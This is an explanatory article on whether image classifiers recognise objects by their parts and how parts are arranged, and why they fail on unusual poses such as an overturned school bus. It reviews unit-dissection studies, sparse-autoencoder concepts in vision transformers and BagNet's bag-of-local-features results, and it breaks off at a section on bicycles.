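# Why vision models that rely on object parts fail on unusual poses and contexts

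## Parts, arrangement and pose: the concepts needed

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one category from a fixed list. Modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple numerical operations whose settings, called weights, come from training on labelled photographs. The standard collection for training and testing them has long been ImageNet, with about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. One popular explanation of how these networks work is that they recognise an object by its parts, such as a wheel or a row of windows. People often use the same explanation to account for the networks' mistakes when a familiar object appears in an unusual position or place.

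Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, showed a computer-generated school bus to Inception-v3, a Google classifier that gets about 77% of ImageNet photographs right. Its top label for the front view was "school bus", with a confidence that rounds to 1.0. When they turned and moved the same bus, the top label became "garbage truck" (0.99) in one position and "punching bag" (1.0) in another. They also found a real photograph of a bus lying on its side, which Inception-v3 labelled "snowplow" (0.92).

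*The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) reprinted that photograph as an example of a system that generally recognises school buses but fails on this one. Marcus describes the bus as lying on a snowy road, so both its pose and its surroundings differ from the usual picture of a school bus, and snow is a fairly good predictor of snowploughs. We can't tell from the photograph alone whether the pose or the snow caused the error.

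### From pixels to class evidence

A colour photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel. In a convolutional network, the first layer slides a set of small pattern detectors (filters) across the grid. Each filter produces a new grid, called a feature map, with large values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. The next layer does the same to those feature maps, and so on for dozens of layers. The early layers detect simple patterns such as edges and patches of colour.

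At the end the network has to get from feature maps to categories. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) describes how this works in a common design. The network averages each of the last feature maps over all its positions, which leaves one number per map, and then adds those numbers up with a separate set of weights for each category:

$$y_c = \sum_k w_k^c \, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$$

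Here $A^k_{ij}$ is the value of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ is the number of positions, and $w_k^c$ is the weight that connects map $k$ to category $c$. The result, $y_c$, is the class evidence for that category (engineers call it a logit). As *Weakly-supervised fire segmentation by visualizing intermediate CNN layers* (2021) points out, one can do the sums in the other order:

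$$y_c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

The bracketed term is now the evidence from a single position. $y_c$ is the plain average of this term over all positions, so shuffling the positions does not change it.

The network as a whole may still be sensitive to where things are, despite the averaging step. By the last layer, each value $A^k_{ij}$ can depend on a large area of the original photograph, perhaps most of it, so a single value could in principle encode "windows above wheels". Averaging discards only the positional information that earlier layers have not already built into the features. How much they build in is an empirical question.

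The last step, the softmax, turns class evidence into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum, so the 1,000 probabilities add up to one. The "snowplow" probability of 0.92 therefore leaves 8% for the other 999 categories combined, including "school bus". The categories don't include "none of these" or "abnormal bus".

For each photograph, the training program computes the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label, and then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. The loss has no term for wheels, outlines or which pixels belong to the object, so the network can use any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns that a person would consider cheating. MIT EECS's *Nonsense can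 make sense to machine-learning models* describes a classifier that reached over 90% confidence using mainly the borders of images.

Training also gives a network little reason to learn how parts are arranged. In ordinary photographs, a bus's wheels are almost always under its windows, so a network that checks for this will have nearly the same loss on buses as one that doesn't. Checking would help only where two categories have the same parts in different arrangements, and it is unclear how many of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are like that.

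### How distant areas of an image meet

To check how parts are arranged, a network has to combine information from different areas of the picture. The two main designs do this at different speeds.

A convolutional network combines information from distant parts of an image gradually, over many layers. A typical filter covers a 3 × 3 square of positions. After two such layers, each value depends on a 5 × 5 square, and after ten, on a 21 × 21 square. Real networks also shrink the grid along the way, which makes the covered area grow faster. If a bus fills the frame, its front and back wheels can therefore affect the same value only fairly deep in the network.

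A vision transformer has no such restriction. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) introduced the design, which cuts an image into square patches. A 224×224-pixel image cut into 16×16-pixel patches gives 196 of them. The network turns each patch into a list of numbers and adds a "position embedding", a second list that marks where the patch came from. In self-attention, the network computes a weight for every patch in the image and uses these weights to mix the patches' contents, repeating this for each patch with different weights. Several of these operations, or "heads", run in parallel in each layer. The paper found that some heads drew on most of the image even in the lowest layers, while others drew only on nearby patches.

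*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) compared transformers with ResNets, a widely used family of convolutional networks. In the ResNets, the area of the image that influences a given value grew gradually through the layers. In the transformers, this area was larger from the start and became much more global about halfway through the layers. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) describes transformers as more flexible because self-attention can imitate convolution but isn't limited to it.

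So a transformer can relate the wheels to the roof earlier. It may not learn to do so, because a transformer trained to classify ImageNet typically uses the same labels and the same kind of loss.

### Three claims inside "the model uses parts"

People may mean quite different things when they say that a classifier "uses parts", and evidence for one meaning is not necessarily evidence for the others.

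The weakest version, the *local-feature claim*, is that class evidence comes mainly from patterns confined to small areas of the image, whether or not those patterns have names. A small area of yellow paint with a black stripe would count. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (2019) provides the clearest example, BagNet, which is a ResNet altered so that it can only add up evidence from small patches.

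The more specific *part-detector claim* is that some units in the network respond to things people would call a wheel, a beak or a handle. This is close to the textbook account quoted in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023), in which intermediate layers recognise "parts of familiar objects" and later layers detect objects as combinations of those parts.

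One trouble with the part-detector claim is that objects don't come with an official parts list. Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026), in *Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies*, give the example of a chair, which one can divide into back, seat and legs, or into many smaller surfaces and edges, or not at all. They built two models with explicit levels for objects and for parts, and compared the results with photographs in which annotators had marked the parts. Counting a part as found when the overlap with the annotators' outline reached half of the two areas combined, the models found 2.21% and 1.74% of the parts. Yet the models' internal representations supported picture captioning about as well as those of a comparable model with no parts level. Evidently a network can divide a picture into useful pieces that are not the pieces a person would name. (These models learned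 without category labels, so the percentages don't carry over to classifiers. The ambiguity does.)

The *arrangement claim* is that the model also checks whether the parts stand in the right relations to one another, with the wheels below the windows and the handle on the side of the cup. *MindSet* (2024), a toolbox for running psychological experiments on neural networks, includes a test of this. The test alters a simple figure made of a few strokes in two ways. One alteration moves a part but keeps its relation to the others, so that what was above is still above. The other changes the relation. In the original experiment, people were much more likely to mistake the altered figure for the original when the relations were preserved. In a later study, two standard convolutional networks treated both alterations as equally similar to the original. The figures were artificial, so these results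 may not carry over to photographs of real objects.

Almost any combination of these claims can be true of a network while the others are false. A network could have excellent wheel detectors but be insensitive to where the wheels are. It could also be sensitive to the arrangement of features that have no name.

### Recognition by components

The classic form of the arrangement claim is a theory of human vision. In *Recognition-by-Components*, Biederman (1987) proposed that the visual system splits an object at its sharp concavities (such as the crease where a handle joins a mug) and matches each piece to one of a small set of simple volumes, which he called geons, such as blocks, cylinders, wedges and cones.

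Geons are solids made by sweeping a flat shape along an axis, and they differ in four properties. The shape's edges can be straight or curved (two options). The shape can have full symmetry, mirror symmetry only, or none (three). Its size can stay constant, expand, or expand and then contract along the axis (three). The axis can be straight or curved (two). Together these options give 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 36 geons. Biederman chose these properties because a viewer can identify them from the edges in a flat image, from almost any angle. For example, a straight edge looks straight from nearly every viewpoint, although its apparent length changes as the viewer moves.

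The theory identifies an object by its geons and the relations between them. A cylinder with a curved arc on its side is a cup, but with the same arc across the top it is a pail. Biederman listed a minimal set of relations: which geon is larger, which is above, whether they join end to end or end to side, and whether the join is on a long or a short surface. He counted 57.6 combinations of these for each pair of geons (the fraction arises because "above" and "below" apply to only about 80% of objects). With 36 geons, that makes 36 × 36 × 57.6, or roughly 74,600, possible objects with two geons, and about 154 million with three. Both numbers exceed 30,000, Biederman's generous estimate of how many objects a person can tell apart, so two or three geons in the right relations should usually be enough to identify an object.

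Experiments partly supported this. Biederman and colleagues showed people line drawings for a tenth of a second, some with parts missing. For objects that needed six or nine components to look complete, people were almost 90% accurate with only three or four. In another experiment, the researchers erased sections of the outlines so that viewers could no longer recover the volumes, and error rates stayed above 75% even when people had five seconds to look.

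Biederman acknowledged that none of this tested the particular list of 36. The incomplete drawings kept their remaining parts in the proper places, so they show that a few parts are enough for recognition. They provide much less evidence on the question that matters most here, which is whether people would notice if those parts had moved. The stroke figures in *MindSet* test that more directly.

According to Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational models of vision*, theories like Biederman's assume that the relations between parts and whole stay the same, and stay detectable, in every view from which a person could recognise the object. Most of Biederman's relations stay the same when the viewpoint changes, but "above" changes when the object is turned upside down, so the theory predicts that inverted objects are harder to recognise. The psychologist Pierre Jolicoeur had already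 found that people take longer to name an object the further it is turned from upright. Biederman explained this by saying that the geons are all still there but the "top-of" relations are wrong.

### Pose, occlusion and context

An object's pose is its position and rotation relative to the camera, and it takes six numbers to specify. Three give the position (left or right, up or down, and distance), and the other three are angles called yaw, pitch and roll. A bus yaws when it turns a corner, pitches when its nose tips up or down, and rolls when it tips onto its side. Distance determines how large the object appears and how much of it fits in the frame. Alcorn and colleagues found that Inception-v3 could fail on a bus just because it was too close.

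An object is occluded when something in front of it, or the edge of the image, hides part of it. Context is everything in the picture other than the object, such as the road, the sky and the snow. Pose, occlusion and context tend to change together in real photographs, since a bus on its side is usually in a ditch or surrounded by emergency vehicles. This is the main reason researchers build artificial images, in which they can change one and hold the others fixed.

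An unusual pose is one that is rare or absent in the training images. It is one way for a picture to be *out-of-distribution*, meaning unlike the data on which the model trained. The term is relative to a particular training set, so an overturned bus can be out-of-distribution for a classifier but ordinary for the police officer who attends the crash. Marcus gives the example of a simple network trained to copy four-digit binary numbers that all end in 0. It copies new numbers that end in 0 correctly, but given 0011 it typically returns 0010, because the last digit was always 0 in training. A person who looks at the same examples sees the rule at once and applies it to the last digit too.

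### The puzzle

Suppose that Inception-v3 does only what the local-feature claim describes, adding up evidence from wheels, windows and yellow panels and ignoring where they are. If we cut up a photograph of an upright bus and shuffled the pieces, the total would be much the same, provided the pieces were large enough to keep the features whole. Turning the bus on its side disrupts the arrangement far less, because the wheels, windows and paint are the same and still attached to one another in the usual way.

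If a system relied on how an object's parts are arranged, that would help explain why it failed when the object was turned over. Biederman's theory offers such an explanation for people's difficulty, though people mostly just take a little longer to recognize the object. But if a classifier doesn't use the arrangement of parts, why would turning the object over make it fail?

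## Searching networks for detectors of object parts

The puzzle about the overturned bus is based on the assumption that a classifier contains something that responds to wheels and windows. Researchers can check this because they can read every number inside a network. Much of this work examines one unit at a time, where a unit is a single filter and the feature map it produces. Researchers first find the images that activate the unit most strongly. Then they compare its feature map with hand-drawn outlines of parts, and switch the unit off to see what changes.

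### Matching a unit to a part

The images that activate a unit most strongly are easy to find. A researcher runs thousands of photographs through the network, sorts them by the unit's highest activation (the largest value in its feature map), and looks at the top ten. If nearly all of them show a bicycle wheel where the activation peaks, the researcher might call the unit a wheel detector. In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) objected that earlier claims about part detectors rested mostly on a casual look at a few images.

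Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the casual look with a measurement. They merged several collections of photographs in which people had outlined and labelled things, mostly pixel by pixel, including 234 kinds of part. For each unit, they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole collection. They then enlarged each feature map to the size of its photograph and kept the area above that level. If $M_k(x)$ is this area for unit $k$ in photograph $x$, and $L_c(x)$ is the area that people had labelled as concept $c$, the score is the overlap divided by the two areas combined, summed over photographs:

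$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The score is 1 if the two areas always coincide and 0 if they never overlap. Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector for a concept if its score for that concept exceeded 0.04. If a unit passed for several concepts, they labeled it with the highest-scoring one.

The threshold of 0.04 is low, since two areas of equal size reach it when only about 8% of each overlaps the other. Bau and colleagues report that a different threshold changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared. For a single unit, however, the label "wheel" means only that, of the concepts on the list, wheels match its responses best.

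People also checked the automatic labels for a version of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained to classify scenes. They agreed on a meaning for 194 of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer. For those units, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels. Detectors for colours and textures dominated the early layers, and more detectors for objects and parts appeared in the last one, much as the textbook account predicts.

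### How many parts turn up

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues started with 105 kinds of part from 16 kinds of object and tested whether anything in AlexNet could detect each one. Their network was trained first on ImageNet and then to locate objects.

The researchers made part detectors easier to find in several ways. They looked only inside the box that contained the object, and they used photographs from the network's own training set. For each unit and part, they fitted a correction that moved and resized the unit's response to match the part's outline. They also searched for the best combination of units in each layer, in case several units detected a part together. A detection counted as correct if its overlap score with the part was at least 0.4, ten times the threshold in *Network Dissection*. The detector as a whole passed if its average precision, a measure that rises as more instances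 are found and falls with false alarms, was above 30%.

With this help, 34 of the 105 parts had a detector. Most were either large, like torsos, or very typical of their object, like wheels. A single unit found people's heads with an average precision of 58%, while the best combination of units for people's feet reached less than 3%. When the researchers ignored false alarms and required only that a combination find more than half of a part's instances, 71 parts passed. So the network had units that responded to most of the parts, but many of those units also responded to many other things.

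The same study measured how much hand-picked examples can mislead. For each kind of object, annotators saw the ten images that activated a unit most strongly and said whether the highlighted areas showed the same thing in at least seven. By this test, 59 of the 105 parts had a detector. The network hadn't changed, but the annotators never saw the unit's weaker responses, where most of the false alarms would be.

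Even by this generous test, few units were part detectors. For a typical kind of object, about 18 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer (7%) responded consistently to a part. Another 10% responded to colours, textures, pieces of parts or groups of parts, and 3% to backgrounds such as grass or road. Most of the rest did not respond to anything the annotators could name.

Some units also responded to several different parts. One responded to car wheels, cow legs and cat paws. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues wondered whether these parts had something in common that people don't notice. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) rejected that explanation for a similar unit in InceptionV1, a predecessor of Inception-v3, which responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. When they generated images to activate the unit as strongly as possible, the images contained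 eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a shared feature. When such a unit is active, you can't tell from its value alone whether the picture contains a car or a cat.

### From existing to being used

A network can contain a wheel detector without its decisions depending on that detector. It can also make the same decisions with far fewer detectors, as Bau and colleagues showed with the last convolutional layer of AlexNet. At each position, the layer's 256 units produce 256 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a 256-dimensional space. The researchers rotated this space at random, so that each new unit was a mixture of all the old ones. If the next layer first undoes the rotation, the network's output is exactly the same for every image. Yet the number of different concepts that had a detector fell by 80%.

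The rotated network still has whatever information about wheels the original had, but it is spread over many units. Researchers can therefore learn very little about how a network reaches its decisions by counting detectors, and have to intervene on the network to find out.

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues tested each unit by setting its feature map to zero and measuring how far the score for the correct category fell, averaged over all pictures in that category. For each category, only about 9 of the 256 units made a clear difference. The average score was 69.2 with every unit working. Switching off the important units together lowered it by 48.6, whereas switching off all the others lowered it by 28.8.

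Annotators identified about 40% of the important units as part detectors, compared with only 7% of all units. This is fairly good evidence that AlexNet used parts, but weaker evidence that it used mainly parts, because another 30% of the important units responded to other nameable things (mostly pieces or groups of parts), 4% to backgrounds, and 18% to nothing that anyone could name. The local-feature claim fits these results better than the part-detector claim.

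The researchers also blacked out parts in the photographs themselves. The score for buses depended largely on the windows, the score for cars on doors and wheels, and the score for bicycles almost entirely on wheels. Parts that mattered more tended to have better detectors (a correlation of 0.65). But importance correlated more strongly with the size of the part (0.87), and blacking out a larger part removes more of the picture. Ordinary photographs also don't contain window-shaped black patches, so the patches themselves may cause some of the drop in score. Switching off units has a similar problem, since the later layers receive combinations of values that never occurred in training.

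### A car detector that depends on position

These experiments don't show how the network combines parts. Olah and colleagues studied this by examining the weights between units. In the middle of InceptionV1, they found a unit that detects cars. Its inputs include units in the previous layers that respond to windows, car bodies and wheels. Because a convolution has a separate weight for each position in a small square, the weights show where each part has to be. Windows at the top of the square excite the car unit, as do wheels at the bottom.

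This supports a small part of the arrangement claim in an ordinary classifier. A unit that ignored arrangement would have similar weights for wheels at the top and at the bottom. The network's final averaging step doesn't undo this check because it happens afterward. InceptionV1 is therefore not a pure bag of parts, but it could still add up evidence from car-sized areas without checking how those areas relate to one another.

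The same network detects dog heads in a similar way. Over three layers, one group of units responds to heads that face left and a mirrored group to heads that face right. Each group suppresses the other, and later units respond to both. This somewhat surprised Olah and colleagues, because training could have produced units that respond to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. They add that other connections bypass the left and right groups, so the network may well detect heads from such jumbles too.

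The car unit's weights suggest one answer to the puzzle of the overturned bus. An overturned car has its wheels above its windows, so the unit should respond less to it than to an upright car.

Olah and colleagues' work on simpler units suggests another answer that doesn't involve arrangement. InceptionV1 has a family of curve detectors, each of which responds to curves at one angle. When the researchers rotated a picture, the active detector gradually stopped responding and the next one in the family took over. Together, these detectors cover every angle. The network may not have the same coverage for rows of windows, which are nearly always horizontal in training photographs. The puzzle was based on the assumption that a bus on its side has the same local features as an upright one. That is true of the bus, but a detector that responds only to upright windows would miss them, and then even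 a classifier that merely counted parts would fail.

Both answers are predictions from the weights. Olah and colleagues didn't test them on overturned vehicles or measure how much InceptionV1's car categories depend on this unit, which is only one example. The next layer has no separate car unit and spreads the car signal over several units that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition. They think it saves units and works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

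### Extracting concepts from vision transformers

If a network spreads one concept over many units, a search through single units will miss it. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) examined DINOv2, a vision transformer that Meta trained on unlabelled images, using a strict test of whether a unit captures a broad category of things. None of the model's 61,440 original units passed. Of 491,520 features that the researchers extracted from combinations of units, 479 passed, or about one in a thousand, compared with 6 of the same number of random combinations.

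The tool for extracting such features is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to rewrite the first network's numbers. If $a$ is the list of numbers that the transformer holds for one patch of the image, the autoencoder approximates it as

$$a \approx \sum_k z_k d_k$$

where each $d_k$ is an entry in a large dictionary and nearly all the amounts $z_k$ are zero. Researchers call the entries concepts and name them by looking at the patches where $z_k$ is large. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, built a dictionary of 32,000 concepts for DINOv2, with about eight in use for any one patch.

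Fel and colleagues attached a simple ImageNet classifier to DINOv2 and ranked its concepts by how much they contributed to each category. Concepts for whole objects and object parts typically ranked near the top. *CFM* (2026) reports that concepts from CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with captions, also frequently correspond to object parts.

But the top few concepts for many categories also included one that Fel and colleagues named "Elsewhere". In a picture of a rabbit, it is active on the patches around the rabbit but not on the rabbit itself. The concept carries information about the rabbit, even though its location suggests reliance on the background. When the researchers removed the rabbit, the concept disappeared from the background as well. Because attention mixes the contents of patches, a map of where a concept is active may be a poor guide to what it depends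 on. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that showing the most strongly activating images or patches may fail for features of this kind.

DINOv2 retains information about each patch's position, but it becomes less precise in later layers. Fel and colleagues trained simple decoders to recover a patch's row and column from the numbers that represent it. The decoders were almost perfect in the early layers and still worked well up to layer 8, but their accuracy collapsed after that. By the last layers, the positional information had shrunk to two dimensions, roughly one for horizontal and one for vertical location. Three concepts that were active across the entire dataset indicated whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom.

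This is not evidence for or against the arrangement claim. Encoding that a wheel is near the bottom of the picture is different from encoding that it is below the windows. The model could also compute such relations in the early layers, where it has exact positions, and then keep only the result. Experiments that block attention between patches of DINOv2 test the claim more directly.

The names that researchers give to concepts may also be wrong. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, point out that a concept may match a label such as "striped belly" only because striped bellies tend to occur with something else, perhaps a certain background. They made pairs of bird pictures that differ in one attribute, such as a plain or striped belly, and checked whether the matching concepts switched on or off as they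 should. Dictionaries with more concepts matched the labels better but tended to do worse on the pairs, so a good match in ordinary photographs came partly from having more concepts to choose from. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found that the usual measures of how understandable such concepts are don't correlate with one another.

### A scorecard for school buses

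*AtomEx* (Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) uses concepts to explain a model's complete decision. The method sorts the patches of each image into groups that recur across images, then fits a scorecard to the decisions of a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. In the school bus example, each group adds points if it covers enough of the picture, and the scorecard classifies the image as a school bus if the total is high enough.

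The card for school buses has six groups, which the researchers named by looking at them: roof signs and lights, rows of windows, yellow panels, wheels, dark glass, and the road beneath the bus. One bus scored 14 points, where 5 were enough. An ambulance scored 2, for its wheels. The groups are only loosely related to the parts that annotators had marked, scoring 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match), though this is more than ten times what chance would produce. By contrast, *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) describes a system designed to discover parts that reached 0.69 on the same kind of scale, although it was for birds, with 15 annotated body points.

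Cards like this, which use only the area each group covers and not its location, agreed with the transformer on 99.6% of test images, counting buses and other images equally. This is limited support for a part-based strategy that ignores arrangement, because most of the other images looked nothing like a bus. For the five categories most similar to school buses according to the transformer, agreement fell to 85% for the more flexible model from which the card was derived.

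Replacing the pixels of a group with pixels from another picture lowered the transformer's score, on average, about twice as much as replacing an area of the same shape elsewhere, so the groups do cover areas that matter. But when such a replacement changed the transformer's decision, the flexible model changed its own in only 2–4% of cases, and the card did little better. The card predicts the transformer's decisions on ordinary photographs, where parts come in their usual combinations, but mostly fails to predict them when parts have been altered. Tredowicz and colleagues say that their cards are not verified causal accounts.

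Even a perfect card would not rule out that the grouping depends on how parts are arranged. The method reads each patch just before the transformer's last round of attention, when the patch has already received information from the rest of the image. A patch might belong to the "wheel" group partly because there are windows above it. Ruling this out requires a classifier like BagNet, which processes each small patch separately.

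## Classifiers that only count local features

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) tested how well a classifier could do without using the arrangement of features. Their model, BagNet, can't compare distant areas of a picture, but it still classified photographs surprisingly well. An ordinary network's success at the same task therefore doesn't prove that it does more than add up local features.

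The idea of classifying by counting local features is older than deep learning. A bag-of-words program sorts documents by how often each word occurs, ignoring word order. In the 2000s, researchers began to treat pictures the same way. They cut small patches out of many photographs, grouped similar patches into a vocabulary of "visual words", and described each new picture by how often each visual word occurred in it. *Introduction to the Bag of Features Paradigm for Image Classification and Retrieval* (2011) describes one version that used grey patches of 11 × 11 pixels. On ImageNet, the best of these bag-of-features models placed the correct category among their five highest scores for about 75% of the pictures (a measure called top-5 accuracy).

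### How BagNet works

BagNet uses a neural network in place of the vocabulary. Brendel and Bethge started with ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, and replaced most of its 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters. A 1 × 1 filter combines the values of different feature maps at one position and takes nothing from neighbouring positions, so it doesn't enlarge the area of the image that influences each value. They made three versions, BagNet-9, BagNet-17 and BagNet-33, named after the maximum width of this area in pixels. They explain in *bag of local features models*, the page that accompanies their code, that this is equivalent to splitting the image into separate patches, although the image doesn't actually have to be cut up.

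For each patch, the network computes 2,048 numbers and turns them into evidence for every category. It then averages this evidence over all patches, which is the same final step as in an ordinary ResNet-50. But each value in the ResNet's last feature maps can depend on the whole picture, while the numbers for a BagNet patch depend on at most 33 × 33 pixels, or about 2% of a 224 × 224 image.

BagNet is sensitive to arrangement only within a patch. If a bird is small enough for its eye and beak to fit into 33 pixels, BagNet-33 can learn that the eye belongs above the beak. It can't detect whether the head is on the correct end of the body unless the whole bird fits too.

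### How far small patches go

BagNet-33 reached 87.6% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. BagNet-17 reached 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet, although each of its patches covers only 0.6% of the image.

Top-1 accuracy, which counts only the highest-scoring category, is a harder test. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) lists it for all three BagNets. *CNNs Avoid Curse of Dimensionality by Learning on Patches* (2022) gives figures for ResNet-50 networks trained on larger patches, from 64 to 128 pixels.

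| Width of patch (pixels) | Share of a 224 × 224 image | Top-1 accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.2% | 41.4% | Doshi and colleagues |
| 17 | 0.6% | 55.1% | Doshi and colleagues |
| 33 | 2% | 61.3% | Doshi and colleagues |
| 64 | 8% | 66.5% | *CNNs Avoid Curse of Dimensionality by Learning on Patches* |
| 96 | 18% | 72.4% | *CNNs Avoid Curse of Dimensionality by Learning on Patches* |
| 128 | 33% | 74.7% | *CNNs Avoid Curse of Dimensionality by Learning on Patches* |
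| 224 (whole image) | 100% | 78.4% | *CNNs Avoid Curse of Dimensionality by Learning on Patches* |

The two sets of networks were trained differently, so small differences between their results mean little. Still, patches 33 pixels wide provide most of the accuracy, since random guessing among 1,000 categories would be right 0.1% of the time. But the network that used whole images made only a little more than half as many errors as BagNet-33. This improvement may come partly from how features are arranged and partly from larger local features, such as a whole face instead of an eye.

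The result doesn't depend on the details of BagNet. In *Bag of Image Patch Embedding Behind the Success of Self-Supervised Learning*, Chen, Bardes and colleagues (2022) trained networks, without category labels, to give similar descriptions to patches from the same photograph. They then averaged the descriptions of all patches in each photograph and fitted a simple classifier to the averages. With 32 × 32 pixel patches, the classifier's top-1 accuracy was 62%.

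Whether small patches are enough also depends on the task. Djoumessi, Mensah and Berens (2025), in *A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Medical Image Classification*, compared BagNet-33 with ResNet-50 on photographs of the retina. The two were about equally accurate at grading diabetic eye disease (85.9% and 85.7%), but BagNet-33 was less accurate at grading macular degeneration (74.5% against 78.2%). Djoumessi and colleagues note that the damaged areas tend to be larger in macular degeneration, which may favour networks that combine information over larger areas.

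### Fish and fingers

Since BagNet only averages, one can see exactly how much each patch contributed to a decision. Brendel and Bethge drew these contributions as heatmaps for ten randomly chosen test pictures. Most of the evidence came from the outlines of objects and from distinctive details, such as the glowing edges of a carved pumpkin or the eyes and legs of animals. The forest behind a deer contributed almost nothing. (Ten pictures can't show how much BagNets depend on backgrounds in general, which experiments with altered backgrounds measure directly.)

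They also searched all the test pictures for the patches that gave the most evidence for each category. For flamingos, these showed beaks, which the model easily confused with the beaks of other birds, such as storks. For book jackets, they showed printed text, including text on T-shirts and websites. The tench is a large fish that people like to hold up for the camera, and BagNets often recognised it by fingers in front of a greenish background.

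Some local features are parts of the object, such as a flamingo's beak, but others are context. Fingers predict the label "tench" because anglers often photograph the fish in their hands. A classifier can therefore rely only on local features even when its best evidence isn't on the object. BagNet should find a tench on its own in a lake harder to recognise than one in somebody's hands, even if the fish is in an ordinary pose.

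BagNet classifies images almost as well by counting the patches that look like a category as by weighing their exact scores. When Brendel and Bethge replaced the evidence from each patch with a one if it exceeded a threshold and a zero if it didn't, top-5 accuracy fell by only 3 to 4 percentage points for some thresholds.

### Do ordinary networks behave like BagNets?

Brendel and Bethge compared BagNets with ordinary networks directly, because the success of BagNets doesn't show how ordinary networks reach their decisions. The simplest comparison was the correlation between their class evidence. For VGG-16, an older convolutional network with 16 layers, the correlation was 0.70 with BagNet-9, 0.79 with BagNet-17, and 0.88 with BagNet-33. As Brendel and Bethge acknowledge, this is weak evidence that the networks reach decisions in the same way. Two classifiers that learned from the same labels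 and are usually right will tend to produce similar scores even if they arrive at them differently.

BagNet-33's local features are evidently in places that also matter to ResNet-50. When the 100 small squares that BagNet-33's heatmaps ranked highest were covered, about 13% of the picture, the probability that ResNet-50 gave to its original top category fell to 0.29 on average. Covering the squares ranked highest by four standard methods for finding important areas lowered it only to between 0.38 and 0.55, even though those methods had access to ResNet-50 itself. The two networks could still combine the information from those places differently.

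**Texturised images.** If a network ignores arrangement, scrambling a picture should not affect its decision. One can't simply cut up the picture, because the cuts go through features and create new edges. Brendel and Bethge instead used a method from Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*. It passes a photograph through a VGG network and computes, for every pair of feature maps $i$ and $j$ in a layer,

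$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}$$

where $F_{ik}$ is the value of feature map $i$ at position $k$. $G_{ij}$ is large if the two features tend to be strong in the same places, but the sum discards where those places are. The method then starts with random noise and adjusts the pixels until the new image has nearly the same values of $G$ as the photograph. The result is a "texturised" image, in which small areas look much as they did but the overall layout is gone.

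People find many of the texturised images very hard to recognise, but VGG-16 classified 79.4% of them correctly, compared with 90.1% of the original photographs.

This is fairly strong evidence that VGG-16 depends little on the overall layout. Its last layers have a separate weight for every position, so they could have learned to use the layout. However, the images came from a procedure that matches the features of a VGG network, so they are probably easier for VGG-16 to classify than images scrambled another way. The areas that keep their structure also grow as the procedure matches more layers, so the test doesn't show that VGG-16 needs only patches as small as BagNet's.

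**The additivity test.** In a bag-of-features model like BagNet, the effect of hiding one area doesn't depend on what is in the rest of the picture. If covering a wheel lowers the class evidence by 3 and covering the saddle lowers it by 1, covering both must lower it by 4. Let $y(x)$ be the class evidence for picture $x$, and let each $\delta_i$ be a change to a different area. If these areas are far enough apart that no patch touches two of them, then

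$$y(x) - y\Big(x + \sum_i \delta_i\Big) = \sum_i \big(y(x) - y(x + \delta_i)\big)$$

The left side is the drop from making all the changes at once, and the right side is the sum of the drops from making each one separately. The two sides would generally differ in a network that checks whether the wheels are attached to a frame.

Brendel and Bethge divided pictures into a grid of squares and replaced every second square in every second row with its average colour, which hid about a quarter of each picture. They then correlated the drop in class score from hiding all of these squares together with the sum of the drops from hiding each one alone. In VGG-16, they found few interactions between areas more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks, such as ResNets and DenseNets, showed more interaction between distant areas.

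A high correlation shows that the drop from hiding everything and the sum of the separate drops rise and fall together, but additivity requires them to be equal. If the first were always twice the second, the correlation would still be perfect. The test can therefore miss some interactions, even in VGG-16.

### A bicycle from above

Brendel and Bethge point out that because a pure bag-of-features model adds up the evidence from each local feature, a picture of five loose wheels would contain more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a bicycle.

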